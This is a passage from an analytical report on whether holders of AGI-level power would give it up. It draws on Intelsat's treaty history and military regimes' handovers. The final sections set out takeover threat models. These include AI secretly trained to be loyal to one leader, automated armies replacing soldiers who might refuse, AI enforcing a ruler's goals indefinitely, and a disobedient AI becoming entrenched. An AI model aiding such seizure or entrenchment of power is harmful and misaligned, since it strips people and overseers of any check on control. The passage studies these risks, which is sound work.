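Forethought argues that the United States cared most about the early decisions. The United States wanted satellites in high orbits that could serve poor countries through cheap ground stations, which would help it compete with the Soviet Union for influence there. The telephone company AT&T was planning a system that would mainly serve rich countries. Once Intelsat had chosen and built the system the United States wanted, American control mattered less.

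Washburn's account supports this explanation. He says that President Kennedy had always meant to share the technology, and that COMSAT's managers saw a more international Intelsat as inevitable. Membership rose from 69 countries to 79 during the talks, and COMSAT expected other countries' use of the system to grow faster than America's. That can't be the whole explanation, because the interim treaty guaranteed the United States a majority of the votes however much other countries used the satellites. Washburn was also recalling his own negotiations 14 years later, for a history of COMSAT, and had reason to present them as far-sighted. The treaties confirm most of the terms he describes, but not anyone's motives.

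His interview also shows that COMSAT, the company with the most to lose, did not make the final decision. Its chairman, James McCormick, seemed to take the new terms as a personal defeat. But its representatives were only part of the American delegation, and the State Department or the White House could settle any dispute within it.

The United States still needed its partners. Other countries had to build ground stations or let Americans build them, and each country had one vote in the international body that allocated radio frequencies. Any member could leave Intelsat on three months' notice. The United States lost little military power by giving up control, because its armed forces had their own satellites.

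An AGI project might need its foreign partners much less once it had enough chips, and its AI would matter far more to the armed forces than Intelsat's satellites did. Its lead might also grow, whereas everyone in 1964 expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that the United States would have less reason to give up future influence if it expected to become more dominant.

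### Who could pass or block a decision in "Intelsat for AGI"

Writing for Forethought in January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill set out the plan and attached a draft treaty. The nine founders would be the United States, its four Five Eyes allies, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip production. Taiwan is even more important, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Both could join later. Intelsat faced a similar choice. Taiwan's government left in December 1976, and China joined the following August.

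The United States would own 52% of the project and the other founders 15% between them. Countries outside the project that followed its rules would be "in good standing" and receive 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale in stages to new member countries, companies and individuals. Votes would depend on ownership, but companies and individuals would have no vote.

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions include changing the limits on the AI's specification, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. For these, the draft treaty requires two thirds of the votes, while the summary also requires the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

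The table compares the two rules if every share carries a vote and the eight smaller founders have equal shares.

| Countries in favour | Votes | Passes under the draft treaty? | Passes under the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | No | No |
| United States and seven other founders | 65.1% | No | No |
| All nine founders | 67% | Yes | Yes |
| United States and countries that bought the 23% | 75% | Yes | No |
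| Everyone except the United States | 48% | No | No |

The United States can block any major decision under either rule. The smaller founders have much more power under the summary, where any four of them can block a decision with about 7.5% of the votes. Under the draft treaty, all eight of them together could not block a proposal that everyone else supported.

The draft treaty could also give the United States more power than the table suggests. Some shares carry no vote, and it is unclear whether countries outside the project would vote with their 10%. If the project counts only voting shares, the United States has a two-thirds majority by itself whenever those shares make up 78% of the total or less. They would fall to 78% if outside countries had no vote and companies or individuals bought 12 of the 23 percentage points for sale. The United States might also have this majority on the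 first day, because before the project sold any of the 23%, it would hold 52 of at most 77 votes, or at least 67.5%. It could then loosen the limits on the AI's specification without any other country's support, unless the treaty also included the summary's requirement for six founders.

Enforcing the agreement is also a major decision. The United States could therefore veto any penalty against itself.

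### What happens if the deadline passes

The draft treaty is explicitly interim. Members must make "definitive arrangements" within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If the project built AGI in 2043, for example, members would have two years.

The countdown might start late, because the draft defines AGI as AI that does essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. A project could have a large lead well before its AI met that standard. An expert committee would decide unclear cases, but the draft has no rule for choosing its members. If choosing them counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could do it alone.

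The draft also has no procedure for adopting the definitive treaty. If members treated that treaty as an amendment, the United States could block it. The other members could sign a new treaty among themselves, but it would not bind the United States, which would still have half of the project's computing power on its territory.

MacAskill's draft has no rule for a missed deadline either. If the interim terms continued, as Intelsat's did, the United States would keep its majority for as long as it could prolong the talks. If the treaty lapsed, the allies would lose their votes and their share of the profits, and the ban on training frontier models elsewhere would end. The United States would probably be in the best position to continue alone. Either way, the allies would need other leverage, such as the split weights and shut-off switches in Forethought's plan.

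A better rule would penalize the country that benefits from delay. For example, the American share of the votes could fall by four percentage points on the deadline and on each anniversary, with the other members receiving the difference. The first cut would reduce the American share to 48%, ending its majority, and the fifth would reduce it to 32%, too little to block a two-thirds vote. A 40% cap like Intelsat's would still let the United States block such a vote. The United States would be less willing to sign a treaty with this rule, and might ignore the rule once it had AGI.

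### Negotiating before AGI exists

Another proposal by MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, would bring the main negotiation forward through an international convention that would begin when AI reached a threshold agreed in advance. Technical benchmarks would define the threshold, and a panel of experts would confirm that AI had reached it. The United States would then pause frontier development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties on the problems an intelligence explosion would create.

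The threshold should come before AI causes catastrophic risks and before one country becomes far more powerful than the rest, but late enough for AI to help with the negotiations. Other countries could then bargain while they still had leverage. Under the "Intelsat for AGI" treaty, they might have to negotiate the permanent terms as late as five years after AGI, when they could have much less.

One month is very little time to negotiate an agreement. Intelsat's interim agreement came two years after the law that created COMSAT, and its permanent terms took 27 months to negotiate and another 21 to come into force. AI could help to draft and compare proposals, but presidents and parliaments would still have to accept them. The United States could also resume development at the end of the month if the talks failed. Forethought is unsure whether the enforcement and technical details would work.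 Governments could make agreement more likely by negotiating most of the text beforehand and leaving only the disputed points for the pause.

### A consortium with no end date

An earlier proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), has a stricter monopoly but no interim clause. It would make one international institution the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would require cloud-computing companies to block any outside training run that used more than 10^24 computing operations. The limit in the "Intelsat for AGI" draft is a thousand times higher, at 10^27.

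MAGIC would be open to all countries, and the United States and China might lead it together. It would work in a highly secure facility, cut off from the internet, in a neutral country such as Singapore. It would begin with AI for narrow scientific tasks and move on to more general systems only if it could show they were safe. Members would share the benefits fairly.

The neutral site would keep the United States and China from gaining an advantage by hosting the data centres, though Singapore could hardly defend the facility against either of them. Hausenloy and colleagues don't explain how members would vote, who would choose the director or what would happen to the monopoly after MAGIC succeeded. They also leave aside whether such a ban is politically feasible. Because MAGIC would have no end date, members who became unhappy with it would have to assemble a majority against it.

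### Would enough countries agree?

MacAskill considers his plan unusually feasible for an international project because the United States would give up so little. In return, it would attract foreign researchers, secure its supply of chips and share the costs. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, and the project would pay for runs several times larger than companies would otherwise attempt.

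American leaders who expected AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet might see little need for such a treaty. Forethought thinks they would be more willing to join if they expected an intelligence explosion, but considers this less likely. Leaders who did expect one might also conclude that sole control was worth more than anything the allies could offer.

The nine founding countries have only about 9% of the world's population. Forethought admits that the arrangement is unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but prefers it to a single country making all the decisions. A UN-led project would be more legitimate, but Forethought thinks governments are less likely to agree to one, and the Security Council could paralyse it. China could buy a share of the smaller project and vote, but it would not be a founder and might prefer to build its own AI.

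MacAskill calls the details of his plan "almost certainly off-base" and only tentatively supports having an international project at all. He worries that it would be bureaucratic, make poor decisions and concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would. Forethought's earlier study of Intelsat also left open whether anyone could enforce an agreement against a member that had gained a decisive strategic advantage. Intelsat offers no evidence on this because none of its members ever gained such an advantage.

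## Military regimes that returned power to civilians

Unlike Intelsat's members, who had no army to use against one another, a military government commands troops, and usually no court or parliament can overrule it. Many military rulers have still stepped down while they commanded the troops, so they are a better test of whether people with the means to keep power will give it up. The comparison with an AGI project has limits, because generals need obedient soldiers, taxes and often foreign aid, and AI might let a successful project do without these.

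### How military regimes end

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, records how 280 autocratic regimes began and ended between 1946 and 2010. It classifies a regime as military only if other officers can constrain the leader. A general whom other officers cannot constrain, such as Idi Amin in Uganda, counts as a personal dictator. In a party regime, such as Mexico's for most of the twentieth century, a ruling party controls policy and the choice of leaders.

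About 13% of military regimes ended in a given year, a high rate for a dictatorship. More than half of these endings came without force, through an election or a rule change made by insiders. By contrast, coups, uprisings, rebels or foreign armies ended more than 80% of personal regimes and more than 60% of party regimes. Nearly three quarters of unforced endings led to democracy, compared with fewer than one in five forced ones. Military regimes were the only kind that gave way to democracy more often than to another dictatorship.

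The first two columns below come from an earlier study of 163 regimes, *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (Geddes 1999). The last two come from Geddes and colleagues and show how often leaders avoided exile, prison and death after their regimes fell.

| Regime | Average life | Share ending in a five-year period | Leader safe if a new dictatorship followed | Leader safe if democracy followed |
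|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 8.8 years | 35% | 37% | 63% |
| Personal | 15.1 years | 20% | 16% | 36% |
| Party | 22.7 years | 8% | 36% | 80% |

The earlier study left out regimes that lasted less than three years, most of them military, so it overstates how long juntas usually last. A few very long dictatorships probably raise the average duration of personal regimes. In the later data, military and personal regimes lasted a median of only eight years.

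### Why officers can go home

Geddes explains the pattern by arguing that most professional soldiers care more about the army's survival and unity than about governing. The worst outcome for them is a civil war in which parts of the army fight each other.

She models their choice as a game between a majority faction that would rather be in the barracks and a minority that would rather rule. If the whole army stays in the barracks, the majority gets 5 and the minority 4. If they rule together, the majority gets 4 and the minority 5. If the minority tries to seize power alone, it gets −20 and the majority gets 3. If the majority rules against the minority's wishes, it gets 0 and the minority gets −10. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that each faction does better by making the same choice as the other.

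The game explains why reluctant officers go along with a coup and why they later give up power. When a quarrel over policy or the succession threatens to set units against each other, most officers prefer to withdraw together. Before withdrawing, those in favor sometimes oust those opposed in a bloodless coup. Nearly all the officers can then resume their careers, often with better pay, because a nervous new government wants to keep them content.

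Politicians in a ruling party can't return to barracks as officers can. In Geddes's model of party rule, two factions get payoffs of 10 and 8 when they hold office together and nothing if both lose it. A faction shut out of office still gets 3 while its party rules, so neither faction gains by giving up power. A personal dictator's followers are worse off, since losing his favour can mean poverty, prison or death. The dictator has usually weakened any army or party that might have protected him after he left office. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of personal dictators went into exile or prison or died violently after losing office, which gives other personal dictators good reason to stay in power.

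The economic record fits this explanation. Income per person grew by 0.4% on average in the year before a military regime fell, but shrank by about 4% before the end of a party regime, so officers seem to leave even when the economy is only weak. But military regimes were more common in richer countries, where democracy has better prospects anyway. Geddes found that after allowing for wealth, the type of regime still affected what followed it, though less strongly.

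### Do coups lead to democracy?

A military government usually starts with a coup, and coup leaders often promise elections. Researchers disagree about how much those promises are worth.

Goemans and Marinov (2008), in *Putsch for Democracy*, found that most successful coups before 1990 installed a lasting ruler, while most of those between 1991 and 2001 led to competitive elections within five years. Goemans (2014), in *A coup for democracy?*, attributes the change to foreign aid. After the Soviet Union collapsed, poor countries had to rely on Western donors, who began to withhold aid from juntas that didn't hold elections. Officers whose policies most voters would reject then had little to gain from seizing power, because they would soon have to face an election, and the number of coups fell after 1992.

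An election isn't always the start of a democracy, and some of these coups had overthrown elected governments, which tend to recover quickly. In *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy?* (2016), Thyne and Powell therefore looked only at authoritarian regimes, from 1950 to 2008. They concluded that coups do promote democracy, especially in countries otherwise unlikely to become democratic. They argue that successful plotters need legitimacy and economic growth, and that a failed coup warns the ruler to reform.

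Sceptics point out that successful coups against dictatorships most often produce a new dictatorship. This happened after 56% of such coups between 1950 and 1989 and 50% of those between 1990 and 2015, while democracy followed within two years of 14% in the earlier period and 40% in the later one. The sceptics' main test covers 285 dictatorships and compares the years just after a coup with other years under the same regime, so that lasting differences between regimes can't distort the result. In this test, coups clearly raise the chance of a new dictatorship, but their effect on the chance of democracy can't be distinguished from zero.

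The political scientist Michael Miller objected that this test leaves out regimes so brief that every year of their rule came just after a coup. Eight of the 16 such regimes between 1990 and 2015 became democracies. If the test instead compares years within the same country, coups since the Cold War do go together with democratisation. The sceptics answer that four of the eight began when soldiers overthrew an elected government, and that it would be odd to credit those coups with bringing democracy. That leaves only four cases to decide the question.

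*Clouds with silver linings* (Dahl and Gleditsch, 2023) offers a way to reconcile the results. It finds that coups make countries more likely to become either more democratic or more autocratic, and that the direction depends largely on whether there are mass protests. A divided regime facing mass protests has reason to offer reforms. Without mass protests, the new ruler worries mainly about other officers, and a successful coup tends to make the country more autocratic.

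### Four handovers

In Portugal, a group of mostly junior officers overthrew the dictatorship on 25 April 1974 and promised an elected constituent assembly within a year, which voters chose exactly a year later. Many feared that officers close to the Communist Party would set up their own dictatorship, but Dahl and Gleditsch cite research that credits anti-communist demonstrations in 1975 with strengthening the moderates in the army. The officers kept a Council of the Revolution, which could strike down laws and had sole power to legislate on the armed forces. The 1976 constitution let parliament reconsider the council a few years later, and in 1982 two thirds of parliament's members voted to abolish it.

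Brazil's generals set no deadline for returning power to civilians. Ernesto Geisel, who became president in 1974, promised only that the political opening would be slow, gradual and secure. Voters could put pressure on him because the regime had kept elections for Congress and the opposition did well in them. In 1979 the government issued an amnesty that brought exiles home and protected torturers. In January 1985 the electoral college, which the regime had designed to choose its own candidate, elected an opposition leader after part of the governing party defected. The officers kept their amnesty, and the army, navy and air force kept their cabinet posts until 1999.

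In Nigeria, other officers enforced the military ruler's promise to return power to civilians. General Yakubu Gowon had said he would restore civilian rule in 1976 but withdrew the promise in 1974, and his colleagues removed him the next year. His successor, Murtala Muhammed, announced a series of steps leading to a handover on 1 October 1979. Assassins killed Muhammed in 1976, but his successor, Olusegun Obasanjo, handed over power on the promised day. The officers kept little formal power, although the new constitution protected four of their decrees from ordinary repeal. They also kept a united army, which took power again on 31 December 1983.

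In March 1991, after Mali's president, Moussa Traoré, ordered troops to fire on protesters, Lieutenant Colonel Amadou Toumani Touré arrested him. Touré at first promised to restore civilian rule by about January 1992, and he handed over to an elected president in June 1992. Civilians held most of the seats on his transitional committee, protesters could have returned to the streets, and foreign donors were watching. Touré kept his rank and reputation, and voters elected him president in 2002. A court sentenced Traoré to death, but he later received a pardon.

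### What Chile's officers kept

Augusto Pinochet's colleagues chose him to lead Chile's 1973 junta partly because he seemed to respect rules and lack charisma, but he soon dominated them. His 1980 constitution gave him eight more years as president, after which voters would accept or reject a single candidate named by the junta. The junta named Pinochet, and on 5 October 1988 he lost by 56% to 44%.

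Pinochet still commanded the army, but the other members of the junta could make him accept the result. The head of the air force acknowledged the defeat in front of reporters that night, and he later said the commanders had refused Pinochet's request for emergency powers. An elected president, Patricio Aylwin, took office in March 1990.

The officers had arranged several protections for themselves:

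- A decree of 1978 gave an amnesty for most crimes committed between the coup and March of that year.
- Pinochet could remain head of the army until 1998, and the president could not dismiss him or the other commanders.
- The law set a minimum for the military budget and gave the armed forces 10% of the state copper company's export sales.
- Nine appointed senators sat beside the 38 elected ones.

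The appointed senators show how a reserved power can cancel an election result. Aylwin's coalition won 22 of the elected Senate seats and the right won 16, but the nine appointed senators generally sided with the right, giving it a majority of 25 to 22. The government therefore couldn't repeal the other protections without help from the politicians most sympathetic to the old regime.

It took civilians 15 years to remove most of these powers by negotiation. In 2005 Congress abolished the appointed seats and let the president dismiss commanders. By then centre-left presidents had influenced some of the appointments, so the right had less reason to defend the seats.

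Judges weakened the amnesty by reasoning that a kidnapping was still going on if the victim had never been found, so it fell outside an amnesty that only covered crimes up to 1978. The amnesty also had no force abroad. British police arrested Pinochet in London in 1998 at the request of a Spanish judge, and Britain detained him for more than 16 months before letting him go home. He died in 2006 without having been convicted.

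### Two transfers that officers reversed

Myanmar's generals announced a "roadmap" to democracy in 2003 but set no dates for it. They wrote a constitution in 2008 and handed power to a government led by retired officers in March 2011. Foreign governments could reward progress by lifting sanctions, but nobody in the country could force the generals to follow the roadmap. The constitution gave the officers immunity, let the army's commander choose the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs, and reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for serving soldiers.

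Amending the most important parts of Myanmar's constitution required the votes of more than 75% of parliament. Elected members held 498 of the 664 seats, exactly 75%, so even if all of them voted for an amendment, it still needed the vote of at least one soldier. In Portugal, elected politicians could end the officers' role by themselves.

Aung San Suu Kyi's party won the 2015 election and won again by a landslide in 2020. Myanmar's military commander, Min Aung Hlaing, was due to retire within months. On 1 February 2021 he seized power and declared a one-year emergency. The constitution normally allowed two six-month extensions, but the generals kept the emergency going until July 2025.

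Sudan's officers removed Omar al-Bashir in April 2019 after months of protest, and that August they agreed to share power with civilians for 39 months before elections. A general would chair the ruling council for the first 21 months and a civilian for the rest. Protesters and donors could put pressure on the officers, who kept control of the army, the choice of defence and interior ministers, and a large network of businesses. The army seized full power in October 2021, shortly before many civilians expected one of their own to become chair. Eighteen months later it was at war with the paramilitary force that had joined it in the coup.

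Sudan's officers had more to fear from civilian rule than Chile's. The agreement promised an inquiry into the killing of more than 100 protesters in June 2019, and the civilian cabinet had backed sending Bashir to the International Criminal Court. Civilian control would also have threatened the army's businesses, so fear of prosecution was probably only part of the motive.

Rank may also help explain which coup leaders give up power. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, argue that coups from the top of the army tend to sustain autocracy, while coups from below can open the way to democracy. This fits Portugal's captains and Mali's lieutenant colonel, who handed power to civilians, and the commanders in Myanmar and Sudan, who kept it.

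Sudan's crowds were among the largest in its history, which seems to count against Dahl and Gleditsch's explanation. Koehler and Albrecht studied coups during mass uprisings and found that the army's leaders usually sacrifice the ruler to preserve the regime. Dahl and Gleditsch count even partial moves towards democracy, which may explain some of the disagreement. Sudan did move towards democracy for two years.

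### Safety in return for leaving

A ruler's decision to leave depends partly on what he expects to happen to him. A hypothetical general values staying in power at 50, a safe retirement at 60 and prison at 0. If he has a 63% chance of a safe retirement, the figure in the table for military leaders whose regimes gave way to democracy, leaving is worth about 38, so he stays. An amnesty that raises the chance to 90% makes leaving worth 54, so he goes. A split in the army that reduces the value of staying to 35 would also make him leave, even without the amnesty.

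Goemans notes that General Salou Djibo, who took power in Niger in a 2010 coup, held elections only after securing immunity for himself and his fellow plotters. Geddes thinks such guarantees "may well have hastened" some transitions. In 1999 she also thought they had made little difference afterwards, because new democracies prosecuted few people with or without an amnesty. Prosecutions have since become more common. Argentina annulled its amnesty laws in 2003, and courts there and in Chile have convicted hundreds of former officers and agents.

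Civilians who offer an amnesty therefore have a commitment problem too. Officers who foresee this ask for guarantees they can enforce themselves, such as command of the army or a veto in parliament. Those powers make the promise of safety more believable, but they also leave the handover incomplete and can help the officers return to power.

An amnesty denies justice to victims, which is a serious loss, but unlike a reserved power, it gives the former ruler no say in government. Reserved powers are most dangerous when the ruler's own side must agree to end them, as in Myanmar.

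### What the successes leave out

These cases can easily mislead, because historians write most about the transfers that worked. Suppose 40 of 100 juntas left power, 32 of them with an amnesty, and 48 of the 60 that stayed had also been offered one. The proportion is 80% in both groups, so the amnesty does not explain why some juntas left. A researcher who studied only the 40 that left could wrongly conclude that it did. Geddes finds this bias in research on pacts between rival elites. Scholars have studied Colombia's lasting pact at length, but almost nobody studies the one that Honduras copied from it in 1971, which collapsed the next year.

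Promises to hand over power have the same problem. Like Touré, Mali's 2020 coup leaders promised a quick handover, but they missed their 18-month deadline for elections. A fair test would include every junta that made a promise, even those that never meant it. Even then, the officers who kept their word may have been losing control anyway, or may have expected the next government to treat them well. The figures on how regimes end avoid part of this problem because they cover failures as well as successes, but they can't show what would have happened if a particular junta had received different terms.

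### A safe exit from an AGI project

Researchers and engineers on an AGI project could resemble officers in having other institutions to return to, such as universities and companies. The project's leaders might resemble personal dictators, especially if one of them had the final say over the AI and had dismissed everyone able to oppose him. Leaders would be more likely to give up power if members of the governing group could constrain one another. But Geddes's mechanism also depends on officers' fear of fighting each other. If one faction controlled all the AI, it could expel the others with little risk, so a split would give it no reason to give up power.

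An AGI project's leaders would need to believe they would be safe after the handover. They might have broken laws, sabotaged foreign projects or ruined powerful companies, and Pinochet's arrest shows that a pardon at home may not protect them abroad. A treaty could commit several governments to honour the same guarantee. Geddes and colleagues point out that a surviving army or party can enforce promises of immunity. The project's leaders would need some other protection, such as independent courts, because letting them keep the project would defeat the purpose of the handover.

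The guarantee should cover their liberty, income and personal security, but give them no veto, no right to appoint officials and no access to the model weights. An army that hands over power can seize it again, as Nigeria's did after four years, and so could a project that had kept a copy of its AI.

Immunity promised in advance might also encourage the crimes it covers. After apartheid, South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission gave amnesty only for politically motivated crimes, and only to applicants who fully disclosed what they had done. An AGI project's leaders could receive immunity on similar terms, for acts they disclosed by the day of the handover. They would lose it if inspectors later found a hidden copy of the weights.

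## How temporary control could become permanent

A project that refused to hand over power might still lose it later. Rulers die, quarrel with their allies, face revolts, run out of money and lose wars, and so far none has escaped all of these dangers. Some researchers think advanced AI could remove every one of these dangers. The result would be entrenchment, meaning control that its holders can keep indefinitely because nothing could remove them.

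Long tenure is not enough for entrenchment. Fidel Castro ruled Cuba for about half a century, but aging still limited how long he could rule. A monopoly isn't enough either if somebody else can end it. Congress abolished the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had once held a legal monopoly on bomb material. Even a law that lasts for centuries may not be entrenched, because the legislators who could change it may simply be content with it.

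A related idea is value lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) says it happens when powerful actors come to hold a much narrower range of values than they might have held, and are very unlikely to adopt others later. Those values could persist even if the people in charge changed. Value lock-in therefore differs from the entrenchment of a ruler, who might choose to change his mind or resign but could not be forced to do either.

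### How authoritarian leaders have lost power

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counted the ways authoritarian leaders lost office between 1946 and 2008. He excluded natural deaths and constitutional exits, such as elections and hereditary successions, to focus on leaders who probably didn't want to go. The cause of their exit was clear for 303 of the remaining 316 leaders.

| How the leader lost office | Leaders | Share |
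|---|---|---|
| Insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| A popular uprising removed him | 32 | 11% |
| He stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Someone assassinated him | 20 | 7% |
| A foreign power removed him | 16 | 5% |

Insiders include soldiers as well as civilians in the leader's circle or government. Removing a leader doesn't necessarily end a regime. After Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, the Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union for another 27 years. The figures are therefore better evidence that individual leaders are insecure than that ruling groups are.

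Economic failure has no separate row because it works through the other causes. In Romania, nearly a decade of severe shortages preceded the riots of December 1989. Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn the rioters, but the crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force. Soldiers arrested him within three days and executed him after a summary trial.

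Some rulers escape the threat from insiders. Svolik describes a leader who starts as the first among equals and gradually takes more power. His allies can stop him only by rebelling, and they hesitate because they might fail. If they hold back often enough, he becomes too strong to remove. Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi all reached this point, but a stroke, a foreign invasion and an uprising still ended their rule. To be entrenched, a project would have to be safe from all of these threats at once.

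### Replacing the people who might refuse

The Romanian army could save or destroy Ceaușescu because he had nobody else to send. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could free a small group from this dependence. Their argument has four steps:

1. People who seize power, by force or by dismantling a democracy from within, have always needed many others to cooperate, and enough of those others may refuse.
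2. AI will become able to do these people's work, including fighting, administration, hacking and political strategy.
3. A few people may control that AI. A leader could have systems built to obey him openly, a developer could secretly train them to be loyal to him, or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself.
4. Laws, inspections and rival institutions may not adapt in time to stop them.

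History supports the first step well. The other three are forecasts, and the third is partly a choice, since a government could refuse to buy military AI that obeys one person.

The same technology could protect a government already in power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) says a state is restrained by the risk that soldiers and police it antagonises too much might overthrow it or stand aside while others do, and by the public's ability to revolt as a last resort. Automated forces would weaken the first restraint, and AI surveillance would weaken the second if it let the state predict and stop unrest before it put pressure on the government. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of a dictator whose army and police force are made up of drones and robots designed to be totally loyal.

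Officials can resist an order by delaying it, leaking it or asking for legal advice. LawAI, a legal research institute, has published an argument that AI could put a president's preferences directly into decisions throughout the executive branch. No president could personally supervise that many officials, but AI systems could apply the president's wishes in every case. This would build on powers that American presidents already have, so it might not require a coup or even a new law.

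The order in which AI removes these restraints could matter. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) argues that leaders liberalise when they mainly fear the public and become more autocratic when they mainly fear insiders. If surveillance ended the danger of revolt while a ruler still depended on human colleagues, he would have less reason to make concessions to the public and more reason to purge those colleagues.

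AI could also make the public less useful to the state. A ruler who depends on taxes needs people healthy enough to work and not so angry that they stop. A project that owned an automated economy would have its own income, and a general strike would hardly affect it. It could still choose to treat people generously, but they would have lost one of their main ways to pressure it to do so.

### Goals that outlast their authors

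Death ended Stalin's rule when no rival could. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could preserve a ruler's goals after his death, or a constitution's after its authors were gone. Their case also depends on four premises:

1. Computers can store a detailed description of someone's goals, or an AI that has those goals, almost without error.
2. AGI systems could understand the goals and run an institution that pursues them, so the institution wouldn't depend on each new generation of people agreeing.
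3. The institution could detect and correct any drift in its systems' goals.
4. With enough economic and military power, it could protect itself from rebels, rivals and natural disasters.

They conclude that such an institution could probably last for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. This is a claim about technical feasibility, not a prediction that anyone will create one.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that a dominant power could make its control permanent by training an AGI to enforce a constitution and putting it in charge of the military and police robots. The power would store copies of the original AGI in several places and reload one to check that the working systems still had the same goals after they had learned and changed. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution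 means.

Rulers might also avoid death, through medicine or by copying their minds into computers. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. If most new citizens were AI systems, a government could design them to support it and would then have little need for surveillance.

### Whether loyalty and goals would last

All of this assumes that developers can make AI reliably loyal. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that "machine loyalty" would not be loyalty in the human sense, because AI agents neither fear punishment nor feel attachment to a regime. That wouldn't matter to a ruler if the AI always obeyed. But if its training had gone wrong, he couldn't make it obey with pay, promotion or the threat of prison, which help to keep officers obedient. He might also have dismissed the people who could have noticed the fault.

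An automated army may also be easier to steal than a human one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a cyber-attack could give the attacker control of an enemy's forces as well as disabling them. A single software flaw could allow a takeover that once required hundreds of conspirators. If those in control lost power this way, everyone else would not necessarily be freed, because the hacker, or a disobedient AI, could become entrenched instead.

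The economist Robin Hanson questions whether goals would stay fixed. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 reply to an earlier version of the argument, he observes that firms, cities and nations can outlive everyone in them and still change their values a great deal. He adds that software can also last forever, but it degrades as programmers alter it and its surroundings change.

Simple copying errors are easy to prevent. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of its goals, and each has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted in any year. If the institution compares them annually and repairs any copy that differs from the other two, the chance that two or more are corrupted in the same year is about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance that three or more are corrupted is about 0.001%.

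Comparing copies doesn't reveal a mistake in the original, though, and an attacker could exploit the same weakness in all of them. The original AI would also have to judge inventions and disputes that its makers never imagined, and its answers might surprise them. So an institution might last a very long time without remaining what its founders wanted.

Decay is also less dangerous to an institution that has no competitors. A badly run firm fails because customers can go elsewhere. A project that had eliminated every rival could stay in power even if it became slow, confused and wasteful. Hanson's objection is therefore much stronger if the project's lead doesn't last.

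### Whether rivals and colleagues would remain

Hanson doubts that one AI or organisation will suddenly leap ahead of everyone else, and he sees no other convincing route to a takeover. He thinks immortality alone wouldn't produce one, because it is easy to imagine a world of many competing immortals. He adds that a power that dominated Earth would probably face competition from aliens in about a billion years.

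Forethought expects an intelligence explosion to leave one country or alliance far ahead, but argues that lock-in doesn't depend on this. If defence became much easier than attack, several governments could each entrench themselves at home without being able to conquer one another. They could also sign treaties that their military AI systems would enforce. The objection is that new weapons have ended every earlier period in which defenders had the advantage. MacAskill answers that invention may eventually run out. But nobody knows how soon, or which side the final weapons would favour.

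Members of the ruling group might also turn on each other, which is how most of the leaders in Svolik's count lost office. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) doubts that a state that won the AI race could stay stable, because whoever controlled a superintelligence could carry out a "snap coup" against the rest of the government. But the winner of such a coup would inherit the same AI and have fewer colleagues to restrain him. Disunity therefore makes each member less secure, but it doesn't make the group's control less likely to last. It helps outsiders only if no faction can seize all of the AI. Splitting the model weights and computing power in advance is meant to prevent such a seizure.

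Another weakness, according to *Algorithmic A-Legality*, is that undemocratic governments often justify their rule by delivering economic growth, but AI may raise output while making people's labour worth less. Millions of people who had lost their livelihoods could seriously threaten the government. The threat would be greatest during the transition, while the government still needed human soldiers, and much smaller afterwards.

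### Seizure and drift

A project could become entrenched without anyone planning it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) distinguishes an intentional seizure of power from an unintentional one, in which a government comes to depend on a company's AI for critical operations. Deliberate seizures can also be slow. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson distinguishes an abrupt military coup from an executive coup, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on their power.

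Temporary control could become permanent without anyone intending it, through steps that may each be sensible. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes companies and armies that replace human managers with AI because those that don't would fall behind. Once AI sets the pace, they need more AI to keep up, and eventually they can't switch it off without enormous losses.

A project's temporary mandate could become permanent through repeated extensions. Suppose a legislature gives it five years. At the first deadline, a foreign rival is close behind, so the legislature grants another five. At the second, the project is in the middle of testing a dangerous new model. At the third, hospitals and power stations rely on its AI, and no other body knows how to run it. Each reason could be true, and honest people could vote for every extension. By the fourth deadline, the project might be able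 to keep control however the legislature votes.

Forethought uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the point at which short extensions of control can become permanent. In its example, a world government secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and uses those 20 to secure another 40.

Temporary control can become permanent only if the project's risk of losing power falls fast enough. Suppose the project has a 10% chance of losing power in its first term. If the risk stays at 10%, its chance of surviving 50 terms is about 0.5%. If it can halve the risk each term, its chance of never losing power is about 81%. Even a small risk will almost certainly end the project's rule eventually if it never shrinks, so preserving even one independent threat to the project would be valuable.

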